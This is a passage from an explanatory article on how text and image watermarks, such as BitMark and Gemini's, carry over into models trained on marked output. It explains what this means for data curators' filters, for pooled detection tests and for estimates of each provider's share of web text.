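For images, Kerner and colleagues fine-tuned generators on pictures that carried BitMark and found the mark in the new generators' pictures, even when those generators were diffusion models, which do not build a picture bit by bit as BitMark's generator does. A faint bias is also easier to detect in an image than in a short text, because an image has far more bit pairs than the text has tokens. If training left 51 percent of a picture's bit pairs green, the picture would score about 5.6 standard deviations above a typical photograph.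 A 200-token text with 51 percent green tokens would score only 0.3.

### What a curator learns from the trace

A positive test on a finished model shows that marked text got into its training, but not which documents carried the mark or whether they did any harm. The filter may have missed some marked text, but such text can also get in other ways. Sander and colleagues mention paid annotators who quietly use a chatbot for their work. A developer who starts from someone else's model also inherits whatever that model learned.

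A negative test is weaker evidence. In the earlier example, the filter kept 884 pages, of which 12 were marked and 120 were synthetic with no readable mark. The marked pages make up 1.4 percent of the training set, less than the 5 percent at which the test worked clearly for a tester without the leaked texts. The test cannot detect the other 120 synthetic pages. These experiments also used fine-tuning, so they do not show how strong the trace would be after full training on trillions of tokens, where a model usually sees each page only once or a few times.

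Before training, a curator with a detector can look for marked pages that got past the filter by adding up the scores of all the pages that passed. This takes less computation than testing the trained model. Suppose 10,000 pages passed, and 500 of them are marked pages that scored only z = 2 on average. No single page looks suspicious, but the combined score is 500 × 2 / √10,000, or z = 10. The curator can repeat the sum for each website or topic to find where the marked pages came from, which a test on the model cannot show. As with any pooled estimate, the curator would need to check the result against pages known to be human.

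### Could inherited marks confuse later filters?

A model trained on Gemini's output might write text with a faint Gemini watermark, and later filters would be applied to that text when it appears on the web. The effect on a single page of text should be very small. Even if the model inherited the shift from 50 to 52 percent in every word choice, a 200-token answer would pass the z = 4 threshold about 3 times in 10,000, compared with 3 in 100,000 for human text. The actual rate is probably lower, since a model inherits the bias only in contexts that appeared in its marked training text.

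A model trained heavily on watermarked text could pick up much more of the watermark. Sander and colleagues cite earlier work that deliberately trained models to write watermarked text without special software. The European Code of Practice encourages this kind of watermarking for open models.

Inherited marks do not make a filter discard more purely human writing, because people do not learn the hidden pattern. The extra pages it flags are synthetic, and some may come from models that add no mark of their own. But the filter would attribute those extra pages to the wrong provider, which matters to a curator who wants to keep one company's output and remove another's.

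Estimates of a provider's share are more vulnerable. Ye often got the narrowest ranges with loose thresholds that flag 20 to 40 percent of human documents, where a slight rise in scores gets many more pages flagged. If a large part of the web came from models trained on one provider's marked text, that provider's estimated share would be too high. A reference sample of old human pages would not reveal the error, because those pages have no inherited marks.
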